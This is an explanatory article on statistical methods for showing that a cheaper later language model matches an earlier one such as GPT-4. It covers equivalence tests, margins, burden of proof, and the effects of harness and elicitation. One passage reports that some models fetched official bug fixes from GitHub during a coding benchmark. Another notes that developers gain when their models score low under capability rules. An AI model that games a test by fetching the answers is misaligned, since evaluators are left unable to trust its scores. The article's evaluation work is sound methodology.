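# How to establish that a later AI model matches an earlier one

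## What it means for a later model to match an earlier one

A later large language model matches an earlier one if it can do what the earlier one could, with any difference small enough to ignore. People often claim, for example, that a cheap model from this year matches an expensive one from two or three years ago. Establishing such a claim requires testing both models. The earlier one is called the reference model, and the later one, which is usually much cheaper, is the candidate model. Forecasters use matched pairs to estimate how fast AI is getting cheaper, and regulators can use them to write rules for any model as capable as a named earlier one.

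The usual reference model is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability ranking for about a year, longer than any model since, according to the research group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it, and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released sixteen months later at less than a hundredth of the price, scores 1.66. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65, so GPT-4o mini's lead over GPT-4 is about 6% of GPT-5's.

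Whether those numbers justify saying "GPT-4o mini matches GPT-4" depends on what the speaker means. The speaker might mean only that the two models' test scores agree, or that a business running on GPT-4 could switch immediately and notice only a smaller bill.

### How companies train, sell and test a model

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) estimates that a million tokens fill roughly 2,500 pages of an ordinary book.

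Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Later training turns this predictor into a usable product. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checkers score them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Since late 2024, developers have relied on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

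Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Inference is running the finished model, and the inference price is what a customer pays for it, usually per million tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. Epoch AI blends the two prices, weighting input three times as heavily as output, which gives $0.26 per million tokens. GPT-4 costs $37.50 by the same formula, about 144 times as much.

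Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta does for its Llama models, so anyone with suitable hardware can test those models again years later. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini private and sells access to the models, so outsiders can test them only while the company offers them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Scores are noisy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI estimates that its own scores have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so two models of equal ability would often score several points apart.

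### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that two models get the same score on one benchmark. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-4 scores 67 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and so does Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that sells for 10 cents per million tokens. Few people who have used both would call them equals, and a wider set of tests also shows a difference. Epoch AI applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a growing collection of benchmarks and rescales the results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with GPT-5 set at 150. In Epoch AI's 2026 table, GPT-4 scores 126.19 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 115.35. Frontier models without the reasoning training described above had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the gap of about 11 points is equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

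The date of the match also depends on the benchmark. In the price data, the first model costing under a dollar per million tokens to reach GPT-4's score was GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval (November 2023), Claude 3 Haiku on GPQA Diamond (March 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (February 2025).

A stronger claim is that the two models have the same score on a combined scale such as the ECI. Such a scale makes sense because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which still leaves considerable room for exceptions. GPT-4o mini, at 126.90, matches GPT-4 on this scale about as closely as any model could. The 90% intervals are wide, however, at 120.78 to 130.06 for GPT-4 and 121.02 to 128.65 for GPT-4o mini.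 The data cannot distinguish the two models, but this does not show that they are equal.

It also matters which version of GPT-4 the speaker means. OpenAI released a revised version in June 2023, which scores 121.92, about four points below the March version and five below GPT-4o mini. In its announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-4o mini beat "GPT-4" in a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. According to a footnote, the comparison was between an earlier version of GPT-4o mini and a January version of GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4.

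Two models can have the same score on a combined scale and still be good at different things. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model, and Epoch AI gives the example of a model that performs like a 160 on mathematics but only like a 155 overall. The third claim is that the candidate has the same profile as the reference, meaning that it is at about the same level in each ability separately, which is not true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

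| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2026 table | 126.19 | 126.90 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86% | 82% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67% | 87% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92% | 91% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 1% | 7% |
| Chatbot Arena (rating from people's votes) | 1,186 | 1,273 |

The MMLU and HumanEval figures for GPT-4o mini come from OpenAI and the rest from Epoch AI, so a difference of a point or two in those rows would mean nothing. The twenty-point difference on programming is too large to dismiss for that reason.

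The largest differences tend to be in factual recall. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, includes SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 and GPT-4o mini are within a point of each other on the ECI, but GPT-4 Turbo answers 24.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 9.5%. GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, and o1-preview, from 2024, score 135.78 and 135.77 on the ECI, but 16.8% and 42.4% on SimpleQA.

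Cheap successors are especially likely to fit this pattern, because small models are cheaper to run but have less room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) divides a model's weights into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training lets a developer fit the same reasoning and language skill into fewer weights. Facts do not compress in that way, and in theory a weight can store at most about two bits of factual knowledge. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) supports this with measurements of 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, in which the quality of factual recall rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Some model families were above the trend and others below it, so training does matter, but it shifted the line without changing its slope. A small candidate that matches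 a large reference on a combined scale therefore probably has weaker factual recall, offset by stronger skills elsewhere.

The strongest claim is that the candidate can replace the reference in use. Equal scores in every ability do not guarantee this, because a score doesn't show which answers were right. Suppose two models each handle 80 of a company's 100 typical customer queries correctly. Customers notice no change after a switch if both models fail on the same 20, but if the new model fails on a different 20, then 20 of the 80 queries that used to work now fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls each such loss a "negative flip".

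Negative flips occur even when the newer model is better on average. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that grade how well a document answers a search query. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite graded more accurately overall than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the items that the older model had graded correctly. For nearly all model families, the losses were larger when the prompt included a detailed grading rubric. This evidence comes from a single task, but it is relevant to the common practice of upgrading by changing only the model's name in a company's software.

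Replacing a model is difficult partly because engineers have tuned their prompts to the old one. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moved its product to a new model by running a set of test tasks, rewriting the prompts that failed and running the tests again. The first such move took a couple of months. Anyone who claims that one model can replace another should therefore say for which job, and whether the user may rewrite the prompts first.

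Cost trends and capability rules require different evidence that two models match. A cost trend combines many pairs of models, so it can tolerate errors in individual pairs as long as they are not all in the same direction. Equal scores on a good combined scale are often enough for this purpose. A capability rule determines how authorities treat one model, often because of one dangerous ability, and the developer has a stake in the result. The evidence must therefore concern that ability and be strong enough on its own.

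### What changes between the two dates

Models made years apart are hard to compare fairly, even on one benchmark. The tests change, and so do the training data, the training methods and the way people run the tests.

Developers abandon benchmarks that have become too easy. OpenAI marks two of the tests in *simple-evals* as saturated for its newer models, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. From its o1 model onward, it also replaced a third test, MATH, with a newer version. Two models from distant years may therefore have few tests in common, and those few may not distinguish them. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini both score above 90% on GSM8K and below 10% on the Mock AIME. Evaluators then have to link scores from different tests, which requires additional assumptions.

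Growing training data can cause contamination, where the later model has trained on the test questions or their answers. GPQA appeared in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4 was released, so GPT-4 cannot have trained on it, but a model trained on web pages from 2024 may have. Epoch AI adds that developers sometimes use what they know about a benchmark to guide training, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024. There is also some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The resulting error favors the later model, so pooling many pairs does not remove it as it would random noise.

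A test may not measure the same thing in models trained by different methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024 and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A reasoning model may write several pages of working to reach an answer that an older model had to produce at once, so two models with equal scores may not do equally well on other tasks. Prices are also harder to compare because reasoning models generate so many more tokens for each answer, and Epoch AI left them out of its price-per-token analysis for this reason.

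A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and thinking time that testers use to draw out what a model can do. In Epoch AI's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves 36% of the Mock AIME in its ordinary mode and 78% when allowed up to 32,000 tokens for thinking. OpenAI notes that some testers still open with worked examples or tell the model to play an expert, habits left over from models that were worse at following instructions. Smaller differences in set-up matter less, but they can still change whether two models appear to match. When Epoch AI compared 33 of its GPQA Diamond results with those of another testing firm, the two sets differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4 both score 67 on HumanEval, but in the table that OpenAI published, Llama 3.1 8B scores 72.6.

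## Fixing the ability, the margin and the burden of proof before testing

A tester who sees the scores first can usually find a match by switching benchmarks, choosing another version of the reference model or accepting a slightly larger gap as small. A comparison meant to convince other people therefore needs a written plan, dated before the first run. The plan names the ability, the benchmark that will represent it and the exact version and settings of each model, and it explains how to score refusals and unfinished answers. It also fixes the margin, the largest difference that will still count as "the same", and states who has to prove what.

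The choice of ability determines which sources of error matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next, from data noise, which arises because another equally good set of questions would have produced a different score. Testers who want to make a claim about scientific reasoning need to account for both, because the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are only a sample of those they could have asked. They can ignore data noise if they care only about performance on those 198 questions.

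### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the two models are equally good. Testers reject this assumption, called the null hypothesis, only if equal models would produce a gap as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time. A small test makes it easy to report "no significant difference", because even large gaps fail to meet that standard. With 20 questions and two models that score around 40%, the gap has to reach about 30 points to count as significant. With 198 questions, it has to reach nearly 10 points, and a true gap of 5 points goes undetected about five times in six.

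Developers often make this mistake when they compress a model by storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none relied on a margin set in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 such published comparisons. In 1,207 of them, the data could not show either that the models differed or that they were within 2 points of each other.

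Drug regulators faced the same problem in the 1980s. To show that two versions of a drug were equivalent, companies would report that they found no significant difference and that their study had an estimated chance of at least 80% of detecting a difference that mattered. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that a study can fail this test because it is more precise. Suppose that any difference under 20 units is acceptable and a study observes a difference of 10. The drugs pass as equivalent if the standard error is 6 units. If it is 2 units, they fail because the difference of 10 is now significant, even though the evidence for equivalence is much stronger.

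### The two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's preferred method reverses the starting assumption, so that the products differ until the data show otherwise. For AI models, let D be the candidate's true score minus the reference's, and let m be the margin. Testers have to reject two null hypotheses:

- D ≤ −m (the candidate is worse by at least the margin)
- D ≥ +m (the candidate is better by at least the margin)

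If d is the observed gap and SE is its standard error, the two test statistics are

t₁ = (d + m) / SE and t₂ = (d − m) / SE.

At the 5% level, and with a reasonably large number of questions, equivalence requires t₁ to be at least 1.645 and t₂ to be at most −1.645. This means that the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, must lie entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The risk of falsely claiming equivalence stays at 5% because the true difference cannot be at both ends of the range at once. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls for a stricter 95% interval, which halves that risk.

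*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, explains that a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. For example, *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 models for equivalence on puzzles in English and Korean. Four scored detectably differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin. When there is too little data to show either a difference or equivalence, the verdict should be "undetermined".

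A non-inferiority test uses only t₁. It must show that the candidate is not worse than the reference by more than the margin, and it ignores how much better the candidate might be. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends it for a new model whose advantage lies elsewhere, such as in lower cost. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a method as more efficient than another if its results are non-inferior and it uses less of some resource, with the whole 95% interval for the paired difference in use below zero. A non-inferiority test suits a buyer, for whom it is no problem if the cheaper model is also better. It is less suitable for a forecaster who wants the price of GPT-4's level of ability, because a candidate far above that level may cost more than is needed to reach it.

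### How many questions it takes

Suppose that two models each score 40% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and that the analysis treats their answers as independent. The standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 198), or 3.5 points, and the standard error of the gap is √2 times that, or 4.9 points. The 90% interval for the gap is ±8.1 points even though the scores are identical, so no result from such a test could establish a match within 5 points.

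The number of questions needed per model, if the models really are equal, follows from a formula that Lakens gives:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the models' accuracy, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false match, and 1.282 corresponds to a 20% risk of missing a true match, split evenly between the two tests. With p at 0.4 and m at 0.05, n is about 1,650. If the candidate is really 2 points worse, which is still within the margin, n doubles to about 3,300.

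The easiest way to make the comparison more precise is to give both models the same questions and take the difference in their scores on each one, which cancels out whatever makes a question hard for both. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of this difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. This is half the variance that unrelated samples would give, so testers need about half as many questions for the same precision.

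| Margin | Questions per model, separate sets | Questions, same set for both |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 10,300 | 5,100 |
| ±3 points | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| ±5 points | 1,650 | 820 |
| ±10 points | 410 | 210 |

The table assumes two equally able models that each score about 40%, one answer per question and an 80% chance of confirming the match. Under these assumptions, GPQA Diamond can support a margin of about 10 points, but not one much smaller.

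Comparing very similar models takes fewer questions, because they rarely disagree about which ones they get right. In Singh's data, a compressed model and its original typically disagree on 4.8% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU questions, and Singh calculates that a 2-point margin needs 749 GPQA questions or 2,164 MMLU questions. These numbers are too low, because Singh's formula allows each of the two tests a 20% risk of failure, which leaves about a 60% chance of passing both. An 80% chance takes roughly 1,040 GPQA questions or 3,000 MMLU questions. A later model with its own training will need more still, because it will disagree with the reference far more often than a compressed copy does. Wang's rule implies disagreement on about a quarter of the questions when both models score 40%.

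Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, Wang estimates that a gap must reach 11 points to be significant with unrelated samples, 8 points with paired questions, and only 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over many answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes less favorable variances. With 198 paired questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the gap that testers can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The two estimates differ because averaging cannot remove differences in which questions are hard for each model. To have an 80% chance of confirming a match within 5 points, testers need a standard error of about 1.7 points. Wang's HumanEval figures suggest that 198 questions could achieve this, but Miller's assumptions give a standard error of 2.7 points, so a pilot run on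 the two models being compared is worthwhile.

Testers must average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Treating ten answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 independent observations makes the confidence interval far too narrow. The interval is also too narrow when testers treat related questions as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several questions on it. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so they carry about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the correct standard error was nearly twice the one that assumed independence.

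A standard error that is too small produces false differences in an ordinary comparison, but false matches in an equivalence test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. An interval that should be ±8 points would then appear as ±3 to ±5, and a comparison that should fail could pass with a 5-point margin. One safeguard, which the paper uses, is to compare two sets of answers from the same model. If the procedure often finds a difference between them, its error estimates are wrong.

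If faulty scoring or unsuitable questions hide real differences, every model looks alike, and adding questions makes the scores more precise and the false match more convincing. The European Medicines Agency considers this a central weakness of equivalence trials and, where ethics permit, favors adding a third group that receives a placebo. AI testers can add a similar check, without any ethical difficulty, by including a model known to be weaker than the reference. If the test does not separate the weaker model from the reference, it cannot show that the candidate matches.

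### Choosing the margin

The best basis for a margin is the decision that depends on the result. If a company handles 100,000 queries a month and can correct at most 2,000 additional mistakes, its margin is 2 percentage points, provided that the test resembles its queries. Medical researchers sometimes base the margin on what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimeter scale, where patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same when the difference reaches 9 millimeters. Schuirmann insists that experts in the subject, not the statistician, should choose the margin.

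A low price does not justify a wider margin. The European Medicines Agency does not let companies justify a wider margin by citing other expected advantages, such as convenience. Those are considered later, when judging whether the product is worth having. A buyer may sensibly decide that a worse model is worth having at a hundredth of the price, but that decision does not establish that the models match.

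Some researchers base the margin on noise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human graders typically disagree by more than that. Noise is a sensible lower limit for the margin, since it makes little sense to require a candidate to be closer to the reference than the reference is to its own reruns. But noise is a poor reason to ignore a gap, because a noisier test would then allow a wider margin.

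Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin can set it at the smallest effect their sample can detect, which is open to the same objection. The European Medicines Agency rejects an "arbitrary achievable margin" and says that researchers should instead admit that they cannot make the comparison. The agency's stricter view seems right for a claim that will support a rule or a purchase. For exploratory work, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) offers a reasonable compromise, which is to report the tightest margin the data support and let readers decide whether it is tight enough. If both models scored 40% on GPQA Diamond, that margin would be 8.1 points with unrelated samples and about 5.7 with paired ones.

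For cost trends, time is the most natural unit for the margin. Frontier models without reasoning training had been gaining about 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a margin of 3 points means "within half a year of progress". Readers can understand this without knowing the benchmarks, but the pace changes, so the plan has to state which rate it uses. Current data are also too imprecise to support a half-year margin when the reference model is GPT-4, the usual choice, because the 90% interval for its score alone is over 9 points wide.

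### What the rule for generic drugs rests on

A well-known margin is the one for generic drugs. Regulators compare how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration peaks. In most countries, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the original must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is the inverse of the lower one, so the result is the same whichever product is the numerator. *Bioequivalence* traces the concern behind the rule to the early 1970s, when doctors reported digoxin poisonings and it emerged that tablets containing the same dose could deliver different amounts to the blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the present limits in 1992.

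Because the whole interval has to fit within the limits, a generic that really delivered 80% as much as the original would almost certainly fail. In practice the ratios are very close to 1, according to *Potential problems and recommendations regarding substitution of generic antiepileptic drugs*. *Generic orphan drug substitution* reports that many agencies narrow the limits to 90–111% for drugs where a small change in concentration can cause harm or make treatment fail. For drugs whose levels vary widely within the same patient, regulators may accept 75–133% for the peak concentration, according to *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations*.

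Testing a generic drug this way relies on a measured link between the drug's concentration in the blood and its effect. The generic contains the same active substance as the original, so if the same amount reaches the blood at the same rate, the patient should respond in the same way. Two AI models with the same score are more like two different substances. There is no comparable measurement of how a 5-point loss on GPQA Diamond changes the work a model does for its users.

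Borrowing the numbers without the link gives strange results. If the reference scores 40% on GPQA, 80% of that is 32%. Guessing scores 25% because each question has four options, so a candidate at 32% would have lost more than half of the reference's lead over guessing.

### Testing on many benchmarks

A plan that names several benchmarks must also specify how to combine their results. If the candidate has to pass all of them, no statistical correction is needed, because a single failure blocks the claim and the risk of a false match stays at or below 5%. But true matches will often fail. If each of five benchmarks has an 80% chance of confirming a true match, and their errors are unrelated, all five will confirm it only 33% of the time. Raising that joint chance to 80% takes over 50% more questions on every benchmark.

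Choosing the best result after testing makes the comparison invalid. Suppose a candidate is worse than the reference by exactly the margin on each of ten benchmarks. It has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck, and a 40% chance of passing at least one. In Epoch AI's price data, the choice of benchmark alone can move the date of the first cheap match with GPT-4 by 15 months. Testing many candidates also makes a lucky pass more likely. If 20 cheap models all fall short by exactly the margin, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

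Testers can avoid the problem by naming one main benchmark in advance and treating the rest as background. They can also apply a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, as *NOLLI* does for its 12 models. A change to the claim itself is harder to correct. A developer may set out to show that its model beats the reference, fail, and then announce that the two are equally good. The European Medicines Agency says such a switch is rarely acceptable in a drug trial, partly because the company will not have chosen a suitable margin before seeing the data.

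### Who has to prove the match

Weak evidence usually fails to reject the null hypothesis, so the choice of null hypothesis determines who is harmed by a poor test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reversed its null hypothesis when it introduced a new wastewater test in the *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010). The traditional test presumed that a discharge was harmless, whereas the new one presumes that it is toxic until the data show otherwise. *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)* objects that this increases the risk of failing clean discharges. That risk is real, and whether to accept it depends on how it compares with the harm from missing a toxic discharge.

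Anyone who claims that a cheaper model matches an earlier one should bear the burden of proof, because a false match makes prices appear to fall faster than they did. They have to reject the hypothesis that the cheaper model is worse by at least the margin.

Some rules cover any model that is at least as capable as a named reference. If the authorities had to prove the match, a small or noisy test would leave dangerous models outside the rule. The developer has the model and can pay for a larger test, so it is usually better placed to prove that its model falls short of the reference. A rule with heavy penalties that guards against little danger might reasonably require the authorities to prove the match.

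Other rules exempt a model if it is no more capable than one already judged safe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has such a provision, with a margin meant to be negligible. Under these rules, the developer should have to show that its model exceeds the reference by no more than the margin.

The table applies each burden of proof to GPQA Diamond, with a 5-point margin and scores around 40%. Both models answer each question once. A real rule would use a test of the dangerous ability instead.

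| Purpose | Starting assumption | Score the candidate needs to overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost claim | Candidate is worse by at least the margin | At least 0.7 points above the reference |
| Rule that catches models | Candidate is not worse by more than the margin | At least 10.7 points below the reference |
| Rule that exempts models | Candidate is better by at least the margin | At least 0.7 points below the reference |

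A better test would relax all three requirements, which gives the party with the burden a reason to pay for one.

Exemptions need particular care when the evidence is an absence of harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. If an unsafe model would give one harmful answer in 1,000 and an acceptable model one in 2,000, this result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77, which barely changes them. Cutting those odds to a twentieth of their original value would take about 6,000 prompts with no harmful answers.

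Under both kinds of rule, the developer benefits if its own model scores low. A larger sample does not help if the testers' prompts and tools fail to draw out what the model can do.

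## Testing the old model and the new one under the same conditions

Outsiders can no longer run GPT-4 as OpenAI first released it. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, lists March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the March 2023 version. The company planned to shut down the June 2023 version on October 23 and GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. Anyone comparing the original GPT-4 with a newer model now has to use results that other people saved.

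### Whether the reference model can still be run

The notice period before a model is retired is the last reliable chance to run it on tests that a later comparison will need. Recent models have had shorter lives than GPT-4, which was on sale for three years. GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on December 11, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises six months for most models, although it announced the end of GPT-4o mini only three months ahead. After the notice period, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a retired model, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host.

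Even while a model is on sale, testers have to request the right version. A dated name such as gpt-4-0314 identifies one fixed version, or snapshot. A general name such as gpt-4 can point to different snapshots at different times, and in 2026 it pointed to the June 2023 version. That version scores lower on the ECI than the March 2023 version, gpt-4-0314, so a tester who used the general name would have made it easier for the candidate to match GPT-4.

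In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists the loss of research on past models among the downsides of retiring them. Anthropic could use preserved weights to run an old model for a regulator, but the commitment does not give outsiders access. So far, Anthropic has made an exception only for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 and which researchers can still request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models. OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model, but its deprecation policy does not promise to preserve the model.

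A model with public weights is the safest reference because its developer cannot withdraw it, but its scores can still vary between hosting companies. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found differences for every model. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and one ignored the requested level of thinking. Hosts handled a recently released model noticeably worse than an established one, so a candidate tested in its first weeks may score too low.

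### When only published scores survive

Old published scores are often good enough to use. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. One exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot tell which ones, because testers often do not report their prompts.

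The most useful records contain the old model's answer to every question. Epoch AI stores these answers for the evaluations it runs, along with the prompts and scores. With such a record, testers can give the new model the same questions and prompts, compare the two models question by question, and regrade the old answers with the current scoring program. But they can't find out whether the old model would have done better with a different prompt, so they can claim only that the new model matches the old one as it was tested on a particular date.

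If only the total score is available, testers can't make a paired comparison, so the uncertainty remains about 8 points, as calculated earlier for GPQA Diamond. If the settings are also unknown, they could add an error of 10 points, as the Claude example shows. Testers can then say that the candidate's score is close to the published one, but not that the models match within 5 points.

### Settings that change a score

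The wording of the prompt matters less than it used to, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, varying the prompt and the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions. Older models were more sensitive to wording, so the choice of prompt matters more for the reference model than for the candidate. Testers cannot always copy old settings. For example, the latest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets the temperature.

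Worked examples in the prompt can help one model more than another. *τ*-bench tests how well a model serves a simulated customer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 of the benchmark's shopping tasks in four set-ups, each with different agent software. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one set-up, tied with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. In the set-up with worked examples, Sonnet's lead over Haiku grew from one task to three. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, much of this could be chance, but a developer could have used either tie to announce a match.

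Some low scores come from faulty connections between the model and the test. For example, the scoring program may miss a final answer in the model's text if its format is unexpected. The developer MiniMax reports that its model scores 23 points higher on *τ*-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a coding agent that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Reading a sample of the failed answers is an easy way to catch such problems.

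For long tasks, such as fixing a bug, a model works inside a program called a harness or scaffold. The harness provides instructions and tools, and controls how much of the earlier work the model can see. Published comparisons suggest that the choice of harness strongly affects scores. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects, switching harnesses changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a related test, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

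Many of these comparisons use a single run in each harness, but scores vary even when nothing changes. In one study that Liu and Han cite, scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs without changes. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Four of the models also attempted 445 other tasks, on which eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points by an equivalence test.

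The exceptions were large and went in both directions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern with three other models. The harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the model, but one model still lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one harness. Most harness changes therefore have little effect, but testers cannot assume this for the two models they are comparing.

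A poor harness may lower the older reference model's score more than the candidate's, making the candidate look too good. Epoch AI reports that harnesses matter most for weaker models. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses, partly supports this. Stronger models' scores varied less between harnesses when partly correct work could pass, but not when only full credit counted.

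Internet access can distort results even more. When Liu and Han let models use the web, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official bug fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han threw out those runs and blocked access.

Testers also have to fix the number of attempts and how to combine the results. Averaging several attempts does not raise a score, but counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds can raise it greatly. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

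The thinking budget can affect scores more than the prompt or the harness, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Mock AIME, though longer thinking also costs more. GPT-4 has no thinking budget, so a plan for comparing a new model with it must state whether the new model may use one.

Finally, many tests use a second model to grade free-form answers, and changing the grader can change the scores. Grading models also get retired, but testers who have saved every answer can have one grader mark both models' work. Saved answers are not enough on *τ*-bench, where a second model plays the customer, because a different customer would have led to a different conversation. Testers have to use the same simulated customer for both models from the start.

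### Three ways to set the conditions

One approach is to test each model the way people used it when it was current. This suits a history of what people could buy, because it shows how much better or cheaper the service became. But the newer model's results also include the effect of improved prompts and software, which might have helped the old model too.

A second approach runs both models in the same set-up, to show how they differ when nothing else changes. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent sufficient for most comparisons between models. But a fixed set-up may suit one model better than the other. Liu and Han cite evidence that models trained on records from one harness score as much as 29 points lower in another. Running both models in two quite different set-ups is a useful check. If the models match in only one, anyone claiming a match should say which one.

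In the third approach, testers give both models the best prompts and tools available today and measure how much each can do. This approach is the most relevant to a rule about dangerous abilities, because anyone who still has the old model can combine it with new tools. It is also the most expensive, and testers must put the same effort into improving both models. To avoid tuning a set-up to the test, they can follow *Harness-Bench*, which chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and measured the gain on others. Someone may still find a better method later. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), the evaluation group METR treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason.

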